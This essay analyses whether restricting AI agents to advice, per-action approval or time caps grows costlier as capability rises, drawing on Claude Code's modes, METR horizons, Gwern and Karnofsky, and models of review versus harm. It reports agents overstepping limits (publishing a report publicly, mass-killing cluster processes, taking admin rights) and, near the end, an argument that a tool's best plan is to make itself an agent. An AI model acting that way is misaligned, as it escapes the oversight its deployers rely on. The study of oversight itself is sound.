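# Does restricting AI agents become costlier as they grow more capable?

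## Tools, agents and the argument that restriction grows costlier

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code, spending money or steering a vehicle. Companies and armed forces that deploy agents usually restrict them by requiring a person to approve their actions, limiting them to giving advice, or letting them work alone only for a short time. Some writers on AI risk argue that as AI becomes more capable, the value lost to these restrictions grows faster than the value that restricted systems produce. If they are right, a safety plan that relies on keeping AI in an advisory role will be hardest to follow when AI is most powerful. The argument goes back to online debates of the early 2010s, when there were hardly any general-purpose agents to test it on.

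Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, shows the trade-off on a small scale. It writes and runs software on a programmer's machine. In manual mode, it asks for permission before most actions that edit a file, run a command or reach the network. Anthropic (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called this a safe default but said that it doesn't let programmers start a large task and walk away.

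Requiring an agent to ask before it acts can prevent damage. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions that an automated check blocked inside Anthropic. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Another tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster, and had queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of processors during training runs. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control. An attentive programmer asked to approve these actions could also have stopped all three.

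Restricting agents means less work gets done. Anthropic reported that among its team and enterprise customers, users of auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the programmer's place, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a body of code). Those users chose the mode themselves, so part of the gap may come from differences between people who switched and people who didn't. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m., let it run until 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. Under manual approval, someone would have had to stay up to approve the agent's actions.

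Human approval also gave less protection than one might expect. Users approved 97% of the requests, and in a study with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous command that the researchers had inserted among ordinary ones. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which replaces the user's approval with an automated check, the default on several subscription plans.

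### Capability, autonomy and the loop

The same model can run in any of these modes. It can also run in a plan mode, in which it proposes changes without making them, or a bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. Anthropic's documentation presents each mode as a different tradeoff between convenience and oversight, and a programmer can switch modes during a session.

A system's capability is what it could do if its deployer permitted it, while its autonomy is how much the deployer lets it do, and for how long, without a person's approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) bases a five-level scale on this distinction and names each level after the user's role.

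| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests next steps | Directs the whole task |
| 2 | Collaborator | Works on its share of a joint plan | Edits the plan, takes over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and works for long stretches, asking for preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the work, requests changes |
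| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Signs off, supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and finds its own way round obstacles | Reads the logs, pulls an emergency off-switch |

The name of level 4, "approver", can mislead, because an approver signs off on only a few consequential actions. An agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy on the scale, however capable it is. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching. Taking tools away from an agent therefore limits its agency rather than its autonomy.

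Writers on weapons describe a similar range with three phrases, which *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines. A weapon with a human in the loop selects targets and delivers force only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human out of the loop needs no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) applies the phrases to automated processes in general, and they fit coding agents reasonably well. Manual mode puts the programmer in the loop, and auto mode leaves the programmer on it. The labels can overstate how much control a person has, however. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is very limited.

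### Three restrictions

The oldest proposal is to limit an AI to giving advice. Such a system, called a tool AI, supplies information or proposals, and a person decides whether to act on them. Claude Code's plan mode comes close, although the agent still reads files and runs commands to explore before it writes its plan.

Requiring approval for each action is a looser restriction. The agent does the work itself but waits for a person to approve each step, so the person's burden grows with the number of steps.

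A cap on the length of unsupervised work lets the agent act freely for a while, after which a person has to review the result and decide whether the agent continues. How much work is lost to such a cap depends on the agent's task horizon, the length of task it can complete unaided. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the standard measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

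METR warns that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a rule that allows an agent one hour by the clock may permit a task that would take a person most of a day. The same rule permits more as agents get faster, whereas a rule written in human working time becomes more restrictive as horizons lengthen. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, so a cap at two-hour tasks would have deprived its users of fairly little. METR published its latest measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and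 that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The same two-hour cap would now exclude most of what such a model can do.

A cap would exclude such work, at least where it cannot be cut into pieces. METR points out that a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system is a long task when each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. A cap does little to hinder the first kind of work but greatly hinders the second. An AI also needs more independence and initiative the longer its task is, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

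### Where the argument came from

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward the best-known version of the advice-only proposal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 May 2012. The post criticised the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The institute's researchers assumed that a very capable AI would be an agent pursuing its own goal, and they hoped to make that goal benign. Karnofsky (2012) replied that most software does not work that way. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

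Karnofsky described tools and agents as both first calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes the action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives to it. Wherever programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace "execute" with "summarise", and Karnofsky expected the result to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe". On this view, restriction takes away almost nothing, because all the intelligence is in the first step.

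According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "oracle AI" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering, and examines ways to control one. Karnofsky insisted that a tool is not an oracle. The oracles in that literature were agents with goals, which people either confined by force or gave the goal of answering well, while a tool has no goals and so no motive to deceive. That difference matters a lot for safety but much less for cost, because in both cases a person has to carry out the recommendations.

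Some of Karnofsky's correspondents had already argued that people would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun other teams. Karnofsky did not really dispute this, but replied that someone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's safety theory, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Karnofsky also accepted that programmers could let the system skip particular steps of human review over data collection once those steps had proved reliable. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator similarly described routinely writing programs that answer a question and, once they did so reliably, giving them the power to act with as little human input as possible. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen (2016) later used such observations to make a general argument that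 tools lose to agents.

### The argument in four premises

Different authors stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A system with autonomy produces more value than the same system under a restriction.
2. This added value grows with capability, and grows faster than the value of the restricted system.
3. It also outgrows the benefit of restricting, as the deployer sees that benefit.
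4. A deployer that keeps a restriction loses ground to rivals that drop it.

Conclusion: as capability rises, restrictions on autonomy become less sustainable.

Premise 1 is true when the waiting and attention that a person's involvement requires outweigh what the person adds to the work. Feng and colleagues note that small errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes, but also that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. Which effect is larger will vary from job to job. Even where the premise is true, it doesn't establish how large the advantage is. In July 2024, AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, had a page on this question titled *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* Its one-sentence answer was that agent-like systems will probably often be more commercially desirable.

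Premise 2 matters much more. It claims that the restricted system falls behind in proportion as models improve, and it is easy to mistake a growing absolute gap for evidence of this. Suppose a system is worth 100 under a restriction and 120 with autonomy, and a better model raises these figures to 1,000 and 1,200. The gap grows from 20 to 200, but autonomy still adds 20%. For premise 2 to hold, the figures would have to rise to, say, 1,000 and 2,000. This happens if the restriction ties the system to something that does not improve along with the model, such as how fast a person reads or how many hours they are awake. It does not happen if better models also give advice that is quicker to check, or learn to pick out the few actions worth asking about.

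Premise 3 depends on how much harm a restriction prevents. A deployer has reason to keep a restriction as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the value it forgoes, and both change as agents become more capable. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes, but it may also hold wider permissions, so that each mistake does more damage, as a mass deletion on a computing cluster would. Premise 3 holds if expected harm grows more slowly than the added value, or if another safeguard replaces the human check, as happened in Claude Code. It can also hold because the harm falls on other people or because the deployer underestimates it, which is why the premise includes the words "as the deployer sees that benefit". In either case, the restriction will not seem worth keeping to the deployer, even when the harm it prevents across society exceeds the value it forgoes.

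If the first three premises are true, even a company without competitors has reason to loosen its restrictions. Premise 4 extends the argument to deployers who would rather keep them, perhaps because they care about harm to others. It requires that no common rule binds these deployers and their rivals, and that the deployers lose customers or battles to more autonomous agents before accidents set the rivals back. Buyers must also be unwilling to pay extra for caution. Premise 4 may fail where one regulator covers a whole market or where customers demand a human signature, even if the other three premises are true.

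The argument concludes that keeping a limit on agents means giving up more over time, which creates pressure to lift it, but people sometimes keep such limits anyway. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, and maintains only that the pressure will remain. Claude Code provides a minor example of both the restraint and the pressure. Anthropic did not make auto mode the default for organisations that apply its configuration for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Sessions there still start in manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, though programmers can turn auto mode on.

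## How to measure what a restriction costs

Premises 2 and 3 are claims about growth, so to check them we need a quantity we can track as systems improve. Let c be a system's capability, V_A(c) the value the system produces when its deployer lets it act alone, and V_R(c) the value it produces under a restriction. Before counting any harm, the restriction costs V_A(c) − V_R(c). Subtracting the expected harm the restriction prevents gives its net cost, and the restriction is worth keeping if that net cost is negative.

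### Three ways for the cost to grow

People who say that restriction grows costlier may mean that the gap V_A − V_R grows, that the ratio V_A / V_R grows, or that the net cost grows because the gap increases by more than the prevented harm does. The table uses invented numbers for today's system and three stronger systems it could become.

| | V_R | V_A | Gap | Ratio | Harm prevented | Net cost |
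|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 120 | 20 | 1.20 | 30 | −10 |
| Case A | 1,000 | 1,150 | 150 | 1.15 | 300 | −150 |
| Case B | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.00 | 1,800 | −800 |
| Case C | 1,000 | 1,150 | 150 | 1.15 | 60 | 90 |

In case A, the gap has grown more than sevenfold, but the ratio has fallen and the restriction is more worthwhile than before. In case B, autonomy doubles the value produced, but the restriction is still worth keeping because the stronger system would do even more damage unsupervised. Case C has the same output as case A, but the system has become so safe that the restriction is no longer worth keeping.

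The ratio matters mostly for competition, and so for premise 4. A company whose rival gets twice the work out of the same model will struggle to match the rival's prices. A deployer without rivals can ignore the ratio and look only at whether the net cost is positive or negative, since a net cost can rise for years and still be negative.

Premise 3 depends on the net cost as the deployer sees it. If outsiders would bear 1,300 of the 1,800 in harm in case B, a deployer that ignores their share compares a gap of 1,000 with a harm of 500 and lifts the restriction. Society as a whole is then 800 worse off.

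Almost no real data come in this form. Anthropic's figure of 25% more pull requests under auto mode is a rough estimate of the ratio at one level of capability, and pull requests vary in value. Testing premise 2 would require the same comparison across several generations of models. Totals also don't show who gains. In the economic model of *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), AI that can work alone yields more total output than AI that only advises, but the least knowledgeable workers tend to gain more from AI that only advises.

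### Amdahl's law and the human reviewer

The main reason to expect the ratio to grow comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If a part that takes a fraction f of the time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives a chip design example in which writing candidate designs takes a fifth of the time. If AI does that step 20 times faster, the whole process runs 1.235 times faster, and even instant writing would make it only 1.25 times faster.

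*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to people who oversee machines. If a person accounts for half the time a high-frequency trading system takes to make a decision, no improvement in the software can make the system more than twice as fast.

A small formula shows how this changes with capability. Suppose a machine needs t minutes for a step and a person needs h minutes to approve it. The step takes t + h minutes with approval and t minutes without, so autonomy multiplies speed by (t + h)/t, which equals 1 + h/t. Here is what happens when approval always takes ten minutes and the machine gets faster:

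| Machine time per step | Ratio 1 + h/t | Steps in 8 hours with approval | Steps in 8 hours without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1.17 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 minute | 11 | 43.6 | 480 |

The machine becomes 60 times faster, but the machine and its reviewer together become only about six times faster. They can never complete more than 48 steps in a working day, because 48 approvals take up the whole day. In this example both the gap and the ratio grow, as premise 2 requires.

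Gwern adds that a large enough gain in speed can justify replacing the person with an AI that is worse in other respects. The table shows roughly how much worse the AI can be, if we assume that every approved step is correct and that a failed step without approval only wastes time. To match the supervised agent, the unsupervised one must get 86% of its steps right when each step takes 60 minutes, but only 9% when each takes one minute. These figures apply only where mistakes are harmless and easy to spot, as when a test suite rejects bad code.

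When mistakes matter, speed is a poor measure of value. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), which favours teams of people and agents over full autonomy, acknowledges that a person can slow down time-critical work. But it treats response time as only one component of value, and accepts a slight delay when human input significantly improves the success rate. It also predicts that the best amount of human involvement will fall as AI improves.

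### The same sum in money

Suppose reviewing a step costs $10. If the machine's work on that step costs $90, the review is 10% of the total. If the work costs $10, the review is 50%, and if the work costs $1, the review is 91%, so dropping it would cut the cost of the step from $11 to $1.

Yet removing the review saves $10 per step however large the ratio of costs becomes, so the total saving grows only if the deployer runs more steps. The gain in net value can also be much smaller than the ratio suggests. If a finished step is worth $500 to the deployer, it nets $499 without the review and $489 with it, so autonomy adds about 2%. The elevenfold cost advantage becomes decisive in markets where competition has pushed prices close to cost. It also determines whether anyone does jobs worth between $1 and $11, which lose money under review.

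The price of a review may change. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. In its model, the cost of automation falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost of verification equals an expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is correct, divided by the expert's experience. That time can range from milliseconds, for an error a compiler catches, to years, for a venture capital investment. If experts become scarce and their wages grow faster than their experience, the $10 review could come to cost $20.

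Catalini and colleagues conclude that the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check will widen. This conclusion follows largely from their assumption that computing power lowers only the cost of automation. AI can also help people check work, and they urge investment in tools for this, though they warn that an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI it reviews.

### Delays that autonomy does not remove

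The ratio 1 + h/t grows without limit as t approaches zero, but other delays in real projects cap it.

One cost is the time a person spends explaining what they want. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a task as a series of decisions. A fixed share are novel, meaning the agent can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to tell it, however good the agent is. In a simulation where 30% of decisions were novel, a more accurate agent that caught most of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but total effort still grew in proportion to the length of the task. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows almost directly from the model's assumptions, and that an agent able to learn during a task could avoid it.

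An agent free to act without approval still needs those instructions. Suppose they take g minutes per step, with or without approval. The ratio becomes (g + t + h)/(g + t), which cannot exceed 1 + h/g. If instructions take five minutes and approval takes ten, an agent that needs one minute per step gains a factor of 2.7 from autonomy, compared with 11 when instruction time is ignored. An infinitely fast agent gains a factor of 3.

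Laboratory experiments, clinical trials and deliveries have the same effect. A drug company that drops a ten-minute approval before a trial lasting several years gains almost nothing. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that steps in real work also overlap. The total time depends on the longest chain of steps that wait for one another, so an approval adds no time if it happens during a slower step. The ratio therefore grows most in work that is entirely digital and needs few instructions.

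The law also assumes a job of fixed size. Liang cites a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, under which people use extra computing power to take on larger problems in the same time. An agent that once spent an hour writing a function may now spend the hour writing a whole program. If the program takes no longer to check than the function did, approval still takes ten minutes, so the ratio stays at 1.17 and only the gap grows.

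### Fewer checks and more agents

Deployers can keep a human check but reduce the delay it causes, for example by having a person approve several steps at once. If a person approves k steps in a single sitting of h minutes, the ratio falls to 1 + h/(kt). For the one-minute machine, approving ten steps at once lowers the ratio from 11 to 2, and approving 60 lowers it to 1.17. But with batches of 60, the agent works for an hour between checks. The deployer has replaced approval of each action with a cap on unsupervised work time, which is a looser restriction. Larger batches also take longer to read. If every extra step adds half a minute of reading, the ratio can't fall below 1.5.

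The number of steps, k, that an agent can safely take between human checks depends on its reliability. By Liang's rule, if each step succeeds with probability p and the deployer wants a whole run to be free of errors with probability R, a person must check every k = log R / log p steps, rounded down. For R = 80%, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right can go four steps between checks, while one that gets 99% right can go 22 and one that gets 99.9% right can go 223.

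Each additional nine of reliability makes the permitted run, k, about ten times longer. If each nine takes about the same engineering effort, as Liang argues, k grows exponentially with effort. This suggests that Liang is too pessimistic in arguing that the need for checks falls only logarithmically with capability. Whether approval becomes more or less of a burden depends on kt, the time an agent can work between checks. If an agent becomes 60 times faster but no more reliable, approval becomes a much larger burden relative to its work, but the burden shrinks if the agent also gains two nines.

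This assumes that people keep giving the agent similar work and expecting the same quality. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models how long an agent can safely run between human checks. That time lengthens as the agent improves, but shortens when the deployer demands higher quality or assigns less predictable work. Deployers who respond to each improvement by assigning harder jobs may end up checking as often as before.

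One person can also oversee several agents, approving one agent's step while the others work. If steps take 60 minutes, a person can keep seven agents busy, since each needs ten minutes of attention in every 70. With ten-minute steps the person can manage two, and with one-minute steps barely more than one. So overseeing several agents at once helps little when the agents are fast. The person can still approve at most six steps an hour, while ten unrestricted agents on one-minute steps would complete 600.

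Even these figures assume that the agents take turns. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies what happens when they don't. Two coding agents may stop at the same time to wait for the same person, one of them only to ask which time zone defines a business day in a sales report. A question that an agent could have settled itself may then delay one that only a person can answer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that reviewers can't check more patches just because a fleet of agents can produce more. Overloaded reviewers can skim, which the book calls rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Skimming shortens h, but it also means that the check prevents less harm.

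### Weighing review against harm

So far the reviewer has appeared only as an expense. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model that includes what the reviewer is for. Let a be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action, and d the expected harm from one unreviewed action. A further number, β, describes how errors spread. A clerk who misreads a supplier's web page places one bad order, whereas an agent may repeat the mistake in every order until someone stops it. The expected cost per action is

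T(a) = (1 − a)r + a·d(1 + βa).

The first term is the cost of reviews and the second is the harm from actions that escape review. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the best policy is all or nothing: review everything when d exceeds r, and nothing when it is smaller. If errors do spread, the last actions to go unreviewed are the most dangerous, and the cheapest policy may lie in between, at

a* = (r − d)/(2βd).

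When the formula gives a negative number, the best policy is to review everything, and when it gives a number above one, to review nothing. The table applies the formula to a $10 review with β = 1.5. The last column shows the net cost of requiring review of every action, compared with the best policy.

| Expected harm d | d/r | Best unreviewed share a* | Net cost of reviewing everything, per action |
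|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 1.2 | 0 | $0 |
| $8 | 0.8 | 0.08 | $0.08 |
| $4 | 0.4 | 0.50 | $1.50 |
| $3 | 0.3 | 0.78 | $2.72 |
| $2 | 0.2 | 1 | $5.00 |

Reviewing every action costs the deployer almost nothing extra when the harm per action is $8, but the extra cost becomes substantial as the harm falls. It can never exceed $10 per action, the price of the review. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that nobody has estimated these parameters, so the table is a guide to the direction of the effects, not their size.

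In this model, capability affects d, the error rate multiplied by the loss per error. Suppose an agent errs in 2% of its actions and each error costs $400, so d is $8. A better agent that errs half as often lowers d to $4 and raises the best unreviewed share from 8% to 50%. But if the deployer trusts the better agent with larger accounts and an error now costs $1,000, d is $10 and the best unreviewed share is zero, despite the lower error rate. If a faster agent also repeats an error more times before anyone notices, β rises, and doubling β halves the best share from 50% to 25%. Greater capability therefore justifies more autonomy when it mainly lowers error rates, and more review when it mainly increases the losses from errors.

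Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, reach similar results from a more general starting point. They write expected loss as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure causes harm at a given level of automation, times the severity of the harm. The best level of automation falls when failures become more likely, when the harm becomes more severe, or when oversight becomes cheaper. Better tools for reviewers therefore make restriction more attractive, while rising wages for experts make it less so.

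Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software update reactivated old code on 1 August 2012. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, or nearly $10 million a minute. A firm like this couldn't have a person approve each trade. Srivastava and Sah suggest, among other controls, a switch that halts trading within five minutes. If the losses had built up evenly, the switch would have limited them to about $50 million, and it would barely slow trading on an ordinary day. The cost of a restriction depends heavily on its form, so a high cost for one form doesn't show that every form has a high cost.

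Choosing which actions to review can save even more. The formula for T(a) treats all actions as alike, but suppose that out of 100 purchase orders, five carry an expected harm of $100 each and the others carry 50 cents each. Leaving aside the spread of errors, reviewing all of them costs $1,000 and reviewing none costs $547.50. Reviewing only the five risky ones costs $97.50, including the expected harm from the other 95. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) describes a general version in which a gate sends certain kinds of decision to a person and lets the agent make the rest, with a penalty for the agent's errors. The saving depends on whether the gate can identify the risky orders. If more capable models are better at identifying them, restriction will cost less as models improve.

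Deployers partly decide whether stakes will rise with capability. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that gives more capable AI wider access to its data and systems, so that a security breach does more damage. The firm chooses how broadly to deploy the AI and how much to spend on defence. If breaches are costly enough, the firm deploys more capable AI less broadly. Choi scales the model's figures to breach costs in American-style industry categories such as healthcare and retail. In healthcare, the best level of deployment falls from 1.50 to 1.00 as capability rises from 0.5 to 2, then rises to 1.68 at a capability of 5. The units are arbitrary, and the dip disappears if access controls stop more capable AI from getting wider access.

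Choi's result is an exception to premise 3, but possibly a temporary one. In the model, productivity eventually grows in proportion to capability, while the security burden grows only with the square root of capability, so past a certain point the firm wants to deploy more with every improvement.

### Private cost and social cost

With a $10 review and β = 1.5 again, an unreviewed action might cause $8 of expected harm, of which the deployer bears $3. The deployer would then leave 78% of actions unreviewed, saving $2.72 per action compared with reviewing everything. Counting everyone's losses, that policy costs $15.70 per action, compared with $10 for full review. The best policy for society would leave only 8% unreviewed.

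Choi finds a similar divergence for financial services. If a breach costs outsiders as much as it costs the firm, the firm chooses a deployment level of 1.84, while a regulator able to control only deployment would choose 0.26. Catalini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to spending on verification. Each firm weighs that spending against its liability, and spends as little as it can when liability approaches zero. It spends more when liability is higher or when there are more agents, because it then has more to lose.

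Liability works only if someone can trace the harm to its cause. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a harmful order may result jointly from a supplier's misleading page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it and the manager who let the agent place orders. Without a record of each step, a court cannot divide the blame, and the deployer has less reason to take the harm into account.

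Deployers may also gain more from autonomy than society does. Suppose autonomy would bring a company 100 in extra profit, 60 of it from customers who leave its rivals. A restriction then costs the company 100 but society only about 40. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models a similar competition in the use of AI generally. Each person's standing depends on a benchmark that rises as others use more AI, so everyone has a reason to use more, although all of them would prefer that everyone used less. Competition can likewise make a restriction on autonomy look expensive to each company even where dropping it everywhere would create little new value.

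When the law requires review, the deployer can't choose to skip it but still bears the cost. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of European data protection law, which they read as requiring human review of decisions with legal effects on a person. They call the saving a company forgoes under such a rule the rule's shadow price, and expect companies to lobby to reduce it. In the example with a $10 review, the shadow price is eight cents per action when the deployer expects to bear $8 of harm and $5 when it expects to bear $2. A company therefore has more to gain from weakening the rule if its agents become more reliable or if it finds a way to shift the harm onto others.

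## Whether systems that only advise must fall behind systems that act

The calculations so far assumed that a restriction slows a system down without making it less intelligent. Gwern disputes this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay gives economic reasons why people will prefer systems that act, and argues that these systems will also be more intelligent, even at answering questions. If both arguments are right, users of an advice-only AI get worse advice and have to carry it out themselves.

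### Why users prefer results to advice

Gwern argues that advice is a substitute for the result people want. A driver who asks for a route wants to arrive, preferably without driving. An investor who asks which share to buy wants the profit, and if the opportunity lasts a few microseconds, the advice is useless to anyone who has to place the order by hand.

The advantage of systems that act over systems that only advise depends on how much work remains after the advice is given. A navigation app leaves its user with an hour of driving, whereas someone who asks for a translation or a mathematical proof receives the finished work. The advantage grows if better AI produces more good advice than people can carry out, but it does not automatically grow with capability. A self-driving car saves its owner roughly the same hour however good the route planner is.

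Gwern expects systems that only advise to fall further behind systems that act, for two reasons. As the machine gets faster, the person accounts for an ever larger share of the total time, as Amdahl's law describes. People who follow a machine's directions also lose the skill to correct it, and may end up introducing more errors than they remove.

### How choosing makes a system more intelligent

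In the half of the essay about intelligence, Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly. A neural network acts when it selects which part of an image to examine closely, how long to compute before answering, or what to store in an external memory. A training program acts when it picks the examples to learn from or tries out different designs for the network. Running an experiment in the outside world is only one of many kinds of action. Gwern claims that choice helps at every level because most data teach a system very little. For example, an image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat would learn more from another cat than from another dog.

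A search for a threshold shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose a chemist wants to know the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a compound breaks down. Each test heats a sample to one temperature and shows whether it breaks down. If the chemist fixes all the temperatures in advance, finding the threshold to within one degree takes about 1,000 tests, one for each degree.

An adaptive search starts at 500 degrees. If the sample survives, the threshold is higher, so the next test is at 750. If the sample breaks down, the next test is at 250. Each test halves the remaining range, and ten tests narrow it to less than one degree.

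| Precision, as a share of the range | Tests with a fixed design | Tests with an adaptive design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 |

Gwern takes the general result from a 2010 survey of active learning, in which a system requests the data it learns from. On a toy problem like this one, such a system needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε), instead of 1/ε, to reach an error of ε. The advantage grows without limit as the target error shrinks, which is what premise 2 requires. The advantage is limited in other cases, such as experiments that compare several treatments. Assigning more subjects to the treatments whose effects are hardest to estimate improves precision by a constant factor, sometimes by 50% or more.

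Yet an AI that only advises can also complete the search in ten tests, by recommending each temperature and leaving the chemist to run the test. The restriction adds ten handovers, which hardly matter if each test takes a day but take up nearly all the time if a robot can run a test in one second.

Testing in batches reduces the number of handovers, as it does with approvals. A batch of nine evenly spaced tests narrows the range to a tenth of its size, so three batches locate the threshold to within one degree. This takes 27 tests instead of ten, but only three handovers.

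The handovers matter more when laboratories are automated. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and begin again with the results. ARIA considers this work early-stage.

### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to communicate, as a tool does, so the strategies open to a tool are a subset of those open to an agent. The agent's best strategy therefore can't be worse than the tool's, and it can be better where actions help.

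This is true of the best possible strategies, but training doesn't always find them. Gwern says the proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and works over a long enough period to benefit from its exploration.

The proof also assumes that unused freedom has no drawbacks. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences to learn about, even if the right one is to do nothing five times. Gwern acknowledges elsewhere in the essay that flexible systems are harder to build, can take far more computation to train and sometimes learn less from the same data. Unused freedom may also expose deployers to attack, since an agent with the password to a payroll system is a target even when it has no reason to log in.

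Even if all its conditions hold, the proof is compatible with the agent having no advantage, or one that stays at 2% forever. Gwern points out that a reader could accept the proof and still think tools and agents equally intelligent. Gwern separately says that the gap "probably grows" as hardware and datasets get bigger and tasks become more difficult and valuable. The essay supports this with a wide range of examples in which letting a system make choices improved its performance, but few of them compare the size of the improvement across weaker and stronger systems.

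### Agency in training and autonomy in use

Many of the actions on Gwern's list take place before a system reaches its users. A robot arm, for example, needs many precise movements in sequence to grip an object, so a dataset of random movements would probably contain no successful grip. The arm has to try its best guess, use the result to improve the next one, and repeat, and people could not practically approve each movement. But it can do all this in the developer's laboratory, and the customer can decide separately whether to let it move without permission.

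The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which took it to professional level, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. The finished program's moves would be just as good if it only advised a player who placed the stones by hand.

Gwern's best commercial example of agents displacing tools has the same structure. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting what a viewer would watch next. It switched to reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a system for the results of its choices, so that its recommendations accounted for later effects on the viewer. The work's lead author called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the system still only recommends videos, and viewers decide what to watch. Changing how the system was trained improved it without giving it more autonomy.

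| | Only advises in use | Acts in use |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from fixed data | A text predictor that answers questions | The same predictor in a program that carries out its suggestions |
| Learned by acting | AlphaGo suggesting moves, YouTube's recommendations | A coding agent in auto mode |

A restriction on autonomy limits a finished system to giving advice. Gwern's argument about intelligence mostly concerns whether the system acted during training. A company can therefore train a system by letting it act, restrict the finished product to advice, and keep most of the intelligence it gained from acting.

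An advisory system rewarded for its effects on people may lose the safety that Karnofsky expected of tools, which rested on their having no goals. YouTube's developers rewarded their system for its effects on viewers, and the lead author said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool, has moved in this direction, since Google presumably tests variants on its users and keeps those that increase usage.

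A tool's advice may also weaken the restriction on it. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could find is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A commenter objected that an agent that never stops would be no help to a tool with a finite task and an instruction to stop. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Turning the tool into an agent is the best plan only if the restriction is costly, so the argument assumes premise 1.

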